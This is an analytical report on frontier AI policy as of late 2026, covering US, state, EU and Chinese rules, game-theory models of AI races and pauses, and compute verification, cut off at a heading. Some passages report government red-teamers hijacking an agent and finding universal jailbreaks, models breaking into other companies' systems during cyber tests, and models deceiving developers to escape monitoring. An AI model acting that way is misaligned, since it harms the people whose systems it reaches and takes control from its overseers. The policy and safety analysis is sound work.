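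The line between civilian and military use is also harder to draw for AI than for nuclear technology. Inspectors can tell a nuclear power station from a warhead factory, but a bank and an army can use the same AI model. The Pentagon, for example, used Claude, which Anthropic had built for general use. This overlap could help, since safety measures built into a commercial model may carry over to its military versions. But an exemption for defence could also spread to AI companies' most advanced work.

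One partial remedy, tried in nuclear power, is to separate the regulator from the agency that wants the technology. The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, made America's bombs and later both promoted and licensed civilian reactors. In 1974 Congress split it up and had an independent regulator license civilian reactors. But Congress left the weapons plants to regulate themselves, and the outside safety board it created for them in 1988 could only make recommendations.

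## What governments have done about frontier AI and what it changed

In the United States, an agency that wants to use frontier AI also helps regulate it. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which hacks foreign computers to gather intelligence, has decided which AI models are good enough at hacking to need government testing. The same administration had opposed almost any check on AI companies until a few months earlier.

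### Washington's change of course

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Mondaq, 2026). In June 2025 his administration renamed the Commerce Department's testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The next month Trump signed an order to help companies sell American AI abroad, with the aim of securing "continued technological dominance" (George Mason University, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*, 2025).

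By spring 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws faster than companies and governments could patch them. A bipartisan group of 32 House members urged the White House to act, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change of approach. The White House then invited AI executives to the signing of an order on frontier models, but abruptly postponed the event. Trump signed a nearly identical version of the order on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

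Under the order, the government uses classified benchmarks to test how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director designates any model above a classified threshold a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which get it early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. All this is voluntary, and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside it unless its hacking ability also exceeded the threshold.

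Officials finished the detailed framework by their 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). A White House official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Neither companies outside the process nor allied governments knew what it contained (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

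The government has a good reason to keep its tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to how it chooses trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria and objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes having the assessments checked by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

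### Changes in what companies did

The best evidence that a government measure worked is a company changing something because of it. Most of the clear examples come from testing institutes that cannot compel anyone.

In 2025, CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and act on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws that let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. When the testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, 2025).

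Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute's testers access that ordinary users do not have, including versions of models without some safeguards. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and the company changed its software, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its filters. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a larger change at Anthropic. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

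These are specific changes to safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and the companies say what prompted them. But the companies chose what to publish, and they might have found some of the flaws themselves. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). For biological misuse, however, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Better safeguards caused the increase, but how much of the improvement is due to AISI is unknown.

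The other documented changes came from political pressure. They include the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the White House's restrictions on other frontier models in the summer of 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration already, in effect, requires government approval before release. The process is officially voluntary, but it seems to work rather like a licence without published criteria or a right of appeal.

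Holding a model back gives banks and hospitals time to patch their software, so these delays plausibly reduced the danger from hacking. But officials who decide in private which companies may release a model could use that power to reward friends. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its briefings. Unlike their largest competitors, these developers could not plan for the review because they had never seen its rules.

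### What governments have learned

Other measures give officials information, which matters only if someone acts on it. CAISI's own tests are one source. A Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier. Karnofsky wanted governments to gather this kind of intelligence about rivals.

State laws provide more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grew out of a stronger bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes how he then built SB 53 around disclosure, on the advice of the governor's expert working group.

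The most extensive duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use its most dangerous model for months before releasing it. Employees who report such dangers have legal protection. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

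California's law defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The models that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 did so during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the law required those break-ins to be reported.

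New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could give the state evidence of whether a company follows its published plan.

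It is hard to say how much SB 53 has changed companies' behaviour, because twelve companies already had safety frameworks before it took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, welcomed similar laws in several large states as a "de facto" national standard. Their support may mean that the laws are reasonable, or that they require little the companies were not already doing. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. Before SB 53, the dispute would only have been about a broken promise, but California's attorney general can now seek a fine for such a violation.

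The fine would be small, though. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity and the risk of tougher laws probably worry such a company more.

### Duties whose effects are still unknown

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The following week, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to oversee its AI policy (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare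 to battle over AI regulation*). The force started work with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The accord had no dates until 3 December. By the end of that month, each company is supposed to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal notes that it sets no penalties for missing a date. An auditor chosen and paid by the company also has a reason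 not to be too critical. Still, four public commitments with dates are easy to check, and a company that misses one will have to explain why to a government whose contracts it wants.

The government's testers have become less independent. Officials at CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Closer contact could get test results to people who can act on them, but it could also make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president or a favoured company.

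Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026 but did not reach the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and by early December it had two serious rivals. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

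| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government sets safety standards and can block models that fail them |

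The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would make developers liable when their models act in unintended ways and harm other people. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Act therefore addresses loss of control more directly than any measure now in force in the United States. It has one Republican backer, and apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would not take effect for 18 months. At the current pace, several generations of models could appear in that time.

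The European Union's AI Act already imposes binding duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold ten times lower than California's. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

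In May 2026 the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay the EU's AI rules. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring software, and its proposal left the duties on the largest models in place. Most leading American developers signed the code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The law applies whether or not a company signs, but signing commits it to more specific steps. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines has made any model safer.

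China's rules have clearly changed what its companies do, but their aims are mostly political. Since 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. A 2024 technical standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. China could use the same system to test, before launch, whether models would help with biological weapons.

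China has begun to address such dangers, so far through guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which officials wrote with companies and researchers, warns of loss of control and of AI that spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The same year, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross. When the laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models, none crossed a red line, though some reached a lower warning level. Neither document has the force of the registration rules.

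### Public support for faster AI

Governments write safety rules for AI, but they also spend money and change other rules to speed up its development. In July 2025 the Trump administration ordered faster permits for large data centres and the power plants that supply them. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. President Biden had also offered federal land for data centres, so presidents of both parties have supported faster building. The EU has set aside €20 billion for very large AI computing centres, and China launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in 2025.

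The four Pentagon contracts described earlier were worth up to $800 million in total, while Congress allowed the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. The contract total is a ceiling, and the contracts paid for many things besides faster AI progress, but the gap is a reasonable guide to the US government's priorities.

It is unclear how much these measures speed up frontier AI. Private investors were already paying for enormous data centres, and some public money probably went to projects that would have happened anyway. Permits and federal land may matter more than cash, because a company with plenty of money can still wait years for a connection to the grid.

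The federal government has also tried to block state AI laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department then joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). In June 2026, a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act proposed to override state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could displace the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

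None of these attempts had ended those three laws by December 2026, but they may have discouraged other states from legislating, or pushed lawmakers towards disclosure requirements and away from limits on what companies may build. A single national law could reasonably replace several state ones, but overriding them before a national law of similar strength exists would just remove the rules.

### Whether safety rules can backfire

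People who want less AI risk can still oppose a particular safety rule, and they often argue that compliance diverts effort. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and time they spend writing reports for a regulator is time they can't spend finding real problems. A rule can also lead companies to work on whatever it measures and neglect other risks. If a company must disclose its test results but doesn't have to run any particular test, it may prefer not to run tests that could reveal problems.

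This burden is real but probably small so far, because the companies that the state laws cover have large revenues and can hire more staff. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks, so a company can use one framework to meet many of the requirements in several jurisdictions. The argument is stronger against a regulator that requires a different test from everyone else's. The American and British institutes' joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that governments can also add to companies' resources, since government testers supplemented the companies' own expertise with scarce skills.

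Today's rules give AI companies little reason to move work abroad, though some argue that strict rules will drive it there. The rules mostly require documents and tests, and complying with them costs far less than moving the best researchers and the largest data centres. Training a model outside the EU also doesn't avoid the EU's duties, which apply to any model sold there. In 2024 Meta decided not to release its newest multimodal models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, but that decision kept a product out of Europe and did not move any research. A rule that stopped a company from training its next model for a year would give it a much stronger reason to move.

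The argument about foreign competitors is harder to answer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed at about the frontier level, and let anyone download its weights. California or the EU can punish a company that sells access to such a model in its territory, but neither can recall the downloaded copies. Domestic rules still reduce the danger from the companies a government regulates, but they achieve less as more of the danger comes from models outside its control. However, a rule that only requires a safety plan does little to help Moonshot catch up.

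A weak law may do harm by taking the place of a stronger one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues this about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. Hashim argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, that it arguably made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could use up Congress's willingness to act. Whether a weak law is worth passing depends on what Congress would otherwise do. If the alternative is no law for five years, a weak law may be worth having, provided it leaves the states free to go further. The case for settling for one is less persuasive now that the Democrats have won the November 2026 midterms and three stronger bills are under consideration.

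No study has measured the effect of any of these rules, tests or subsidies on catastrophic risk itself. There has been no AI catastrophe, and a policy usually applies to every leading developer at about the same time, leaving no similar companies for comparison. Models also change so fast that comparing the year before a law with the year after would mostly reflect changes in the models.

Researchers could instead measure steps on the way to a catastrophe. They could compare how long testers take to break safeguards at companies that a law covers and at companies it doesn't, or check how often auditors find that a company has ignored its own safety plan. Illinois's audits will not produce such findings before 2028, and even if they found that companies follow their plans, that would not show whether the plans are good enough.

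## When rival states gain from mutual restraint

A government can regulate the companies on its own territory, but it needs a rival state's agreement to slow the rival's companies. No court could force the United States or China to honour such an agreement, so it would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to cheating, given how the others would respond. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when that is possible.

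### The temptation to cheat

In this example, two states each choose whether to hold back from building stronger AI or advance. The numbers below are invented and show how much a state values each outcome.

| This state | Its rival | Value to this state |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 |
| Advances | Holds back | 5 |
| Advances | Advances | 1 |
| Holds back | Advances | 0 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But a state gets 5 instead of 3 by advancing if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival advances too. Each therefore advances regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) points out that the popular argument "if we don't build it, then they will" has the same structure, then disputes the argument.

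An agreement can remove the temptation to cheat if cheating is likely to be detected. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Suppose the rival detects a breakout in time with probability *p* and responds by racing too, which leaves each state with a payoff of 1. If an undetected breakout yields 5, cheating yields 5(1 − *p*) + *p* on average, compared with 3 for restraint. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches 0.5, so inspectors who miss half of all breakouts could still deter them.

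If a successful breakout is worth 9 instead of 5, *p* must reach 0.75, and if it is worth 50, *p* must reach about 0.96. The more decisive a lead would be, the better detection must be. Some people want a treaty because they expect superintelligence to give its owner control of the world, but that expectation also makes cheating more attractive.

To deter a breakout, states must be able to detect it within the response window, the time a state has to respond before the other side's lead becomes decisive. Satellite photographs of a secret data centre are no use as a deterrent if they arrive after that. The threat to race in response must also be believable, and here it is, because a state that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by waiting.

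### When an advance endangers both sides

These values leave out the danger that motivates restraint. Suppose that any advance, by one state or both, has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe worth −5 to everyone. Advancing while the rival holds back is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 5 − 10*q*, which falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once *q* exceeds 0.2. Above that threshold, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, even without monitoring.

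| Outcome | Value with no danger | Value with a 30% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This state advances alone | 5 | 2 |
| Both advance | 1 | −0.8 |
| The rival advances alone | 0 | −1.5 |

With a 30% danger, a state does best to hold back if its rival does. If the rival advances, the state still does best to advance too, because it faces the same danger either way and would rather not fall behind as well. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and who will each chase a hare if they suspect that the other is about to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so mistrust alone can keep the race going.

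The more dangerous a state thinks an advance is, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. With these numbers, a state that puts the danger at 25% should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 41% when the danger is 30%, and to 23% when it is 40%. Whether an agreement is feasible therefore depends partly on what states believe about the risk.

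The result also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. I assumed above that it doesn't.

If each state that raced instead added an equal and independent risk of catastrophe, then once that risk exceeded 20%, a state would do better to hold back regardless of what its rival did. Mistrust would then no longer matter.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. People who want to race usually believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this belief is also a reason to fear winning. If it is true, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could overpower their own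 country's institutions.

In their illustrative numbers, each state values mutual restraint at 10, racing at 1, cheating at 2 and being cheated at 0. A state with those values should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they think verification wouldn't need to be close to perfect. But this result depends on the low value assigned to cheating, and a government that expects to control its superintelligence would value cheating much more highly.

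Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that understands the danger could still race. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. If an agreement cut the chance of China building one to below 10%, the United States would choose not to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state can't treat its rival's plans as fixed.

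Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for restraint to become stable. In their model, two states each pause or race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where luck plays a small part, their formulas give these results:

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with how good a safe victory is | Stable outcome |
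|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause |

If the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other sees its only chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on safety tests. The order is weak evidence of a lasting change, since President Trump revoked it. The letters and polls reflect the fears of scientists and voters, which matter here only if they influence the people who could order a pause.

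States' behaviour can also create mistrust. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They had far less at stake than a government does, but the result suggests that a trailing state may be harder to reassure than a leading one.

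Rivals that interact repeatedly can reward each other's restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. At moderate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and the threat of an endless race can deter them from speeding up. At high risk, all-out racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down.

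Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If a firm can hide its newest models long enough, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, and the slowdown collapses. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Whether it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

Better information makes it easier to catch states cheating on an agreement, but it can make a race more dangerous when there is no agreement. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed this danger with a simple model. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance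 of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and cutting corners helps less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
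|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close have a reason to cut corners. But public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge, as in the second row, where there is less enmity and more to gain from cutting corners.

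More competitors usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the table rises to 60%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most could not compete at today's frontier, but an agreement between two governments would still have to allow for others catching up.

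Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck. They found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's odds of winning. In their main example, private information becomes safer once a lead equal to a tenth of the performance a state could gain by abandoning all safety precautions gives it about a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, public information mainly helps by showing states that are far apart that they have little to race for. In more decisive races, its main effect is that states discover they are close together and cut safety drastically to win.

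Two Cold War examples illustrate how information about a rival's progress can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, however, sped up competition by showing Americans that a close rival was ahead. These examples were chosen to illustrate a model of such races, so they don't test it.

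News that a rival is only a few months behind may make a government hurry, which qualifies Karnofsky's advice that governments should gather intelligence on foreign AI. The laggard's response also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

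### Why a pause gets harder to keep

An agreement that both states want to keep at first may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading state and a follower six months behind. Both stop research on stronger AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap with the halted leader, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as it catches up.

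The leader has those 12 months to respond if the follower cheats at the start of the pause. But both states keep accumulating chips, and in Gan's example their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later can do the missing research faster. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

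Gan combines this shrinking window with a game like the one above. Each state gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a breakout that goes unanswered, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. With these values, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. At the start, monitoring would provide that chance even if it took 31 months on average to find a secret programme. As the window shrinks, monitoring must find programmes faster, which costs more.

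Each state gains 1.5 by avoiding a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. In the example, 1.5 buys a system that takes 18 months on average to detect a breakout. This system provides the necessary 32% chance of detecting a breakout within the response window only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. After month 18.9 the window is shorter than that, and at least one state would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

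| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both states commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

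Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, which leaves less to gain by cheating and justifies spending more on monitoring. With half-price monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months is not really a failure, because so little of the pause remains by then that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could overtake it. Cheaper monitoring could also make the pause workable in the last case in the table, since it would reduce the window the states need to 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months a follower with equal computing power would take to catch up.

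The dates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Gan took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and chose the game's values for illustration, without evidence for the underlying values of survival and strategic control. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it follows whenever capabilities are frozen while computing power grows. It also suggests limiting the growth of computing power during the pause, a remedy Gan does not model.

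Gan also assumes that a state loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the example, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout would therefore not be decisive if only that milestone mattered. Gan leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspections might expose, which could both make an agreement harder. The model also covers only one round of decisions at a time, although the prospect of future cooperation might give states another reason to comply.

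Greater danger can make the agreement harder to sustain. Gan's main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both states race, but the scenario used to calculate the effects of a pause assumes an 80% chance. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, the threat is believable from the start, but the states gain too little from the pause to justify monitoring for long.

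### Domestic rules that raise the global risk

Gan also uses the scenario to examine what happens if the leader regulates its own companies while the follower races. One rule caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, so companies must slow down as their models become more dangerous. Without a foreign rival, this rule reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but when the follower is racing, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. Requiring companies to use older models for their research also raises the global chance, to 87%.

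Both rules delay the leader late in development, when its models are already very capable. This gives the follower time to catch up and run equally dangerous models with weaker safety research. Global risk is lower under other rules. It falls to 41% if the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to stronger models and 25% to safety throughout, and to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing safety research. The timing of a delay and what companies do during it can matter more than its length.

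This is a warning for proposals such as the SAFE AI Act, which would let a regulator limit how fast models gain capabilities. It has little bearing on existing American state laws, which mostly require plans, reports and audits.

The finding also depends on the assumption that the first state to reach the final milestone ends the danger from both countries' AI, for example by using its own AI for defence. If the other state's development remains dangerous after the first state finishes, an unrestricted race carries a 99% chance of catastrophe. The cap on monthly risk leaves that chance at 99%, and the rule about older models reduces it to 97%, so neither makes matters worse. The same assumption has an even larger effect on the value of an agreement. A two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first state to finish can remove the remaining danger, and 79% if it can't.

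## Whether states could check that others comply

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring largely determines how long a pause can last. What states would need to monitor depends on the agreement. In a simple one, the United States and China might promise that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each would want to know where the other's data centres are, how many AI chips those centres hold, what the chips are used for, and whether anyone is secretly finding ways to get the same capability from less computing.

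Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to check because they take up space and use electricity, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Even so, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though they probably could after five years of serious effort, counted from when governments start. The Oxford-led team assumed the worst about the technology and the politics, for example that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that a treaty has to cover the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

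### Finding the data centres

Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect sites this large but may miss smaller ones. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a shipping container.

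The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open analysis, in which software for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

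Ownership records narrow the search for hidden clusters. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the rule. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which is a reasonable rate, 10,000 of them would need about nine and a half months to reach the limit. A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would therefore take most of a year or longer to break the agreement, which gives spies and whistleblowers time to notice.

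### Following chips from the factory

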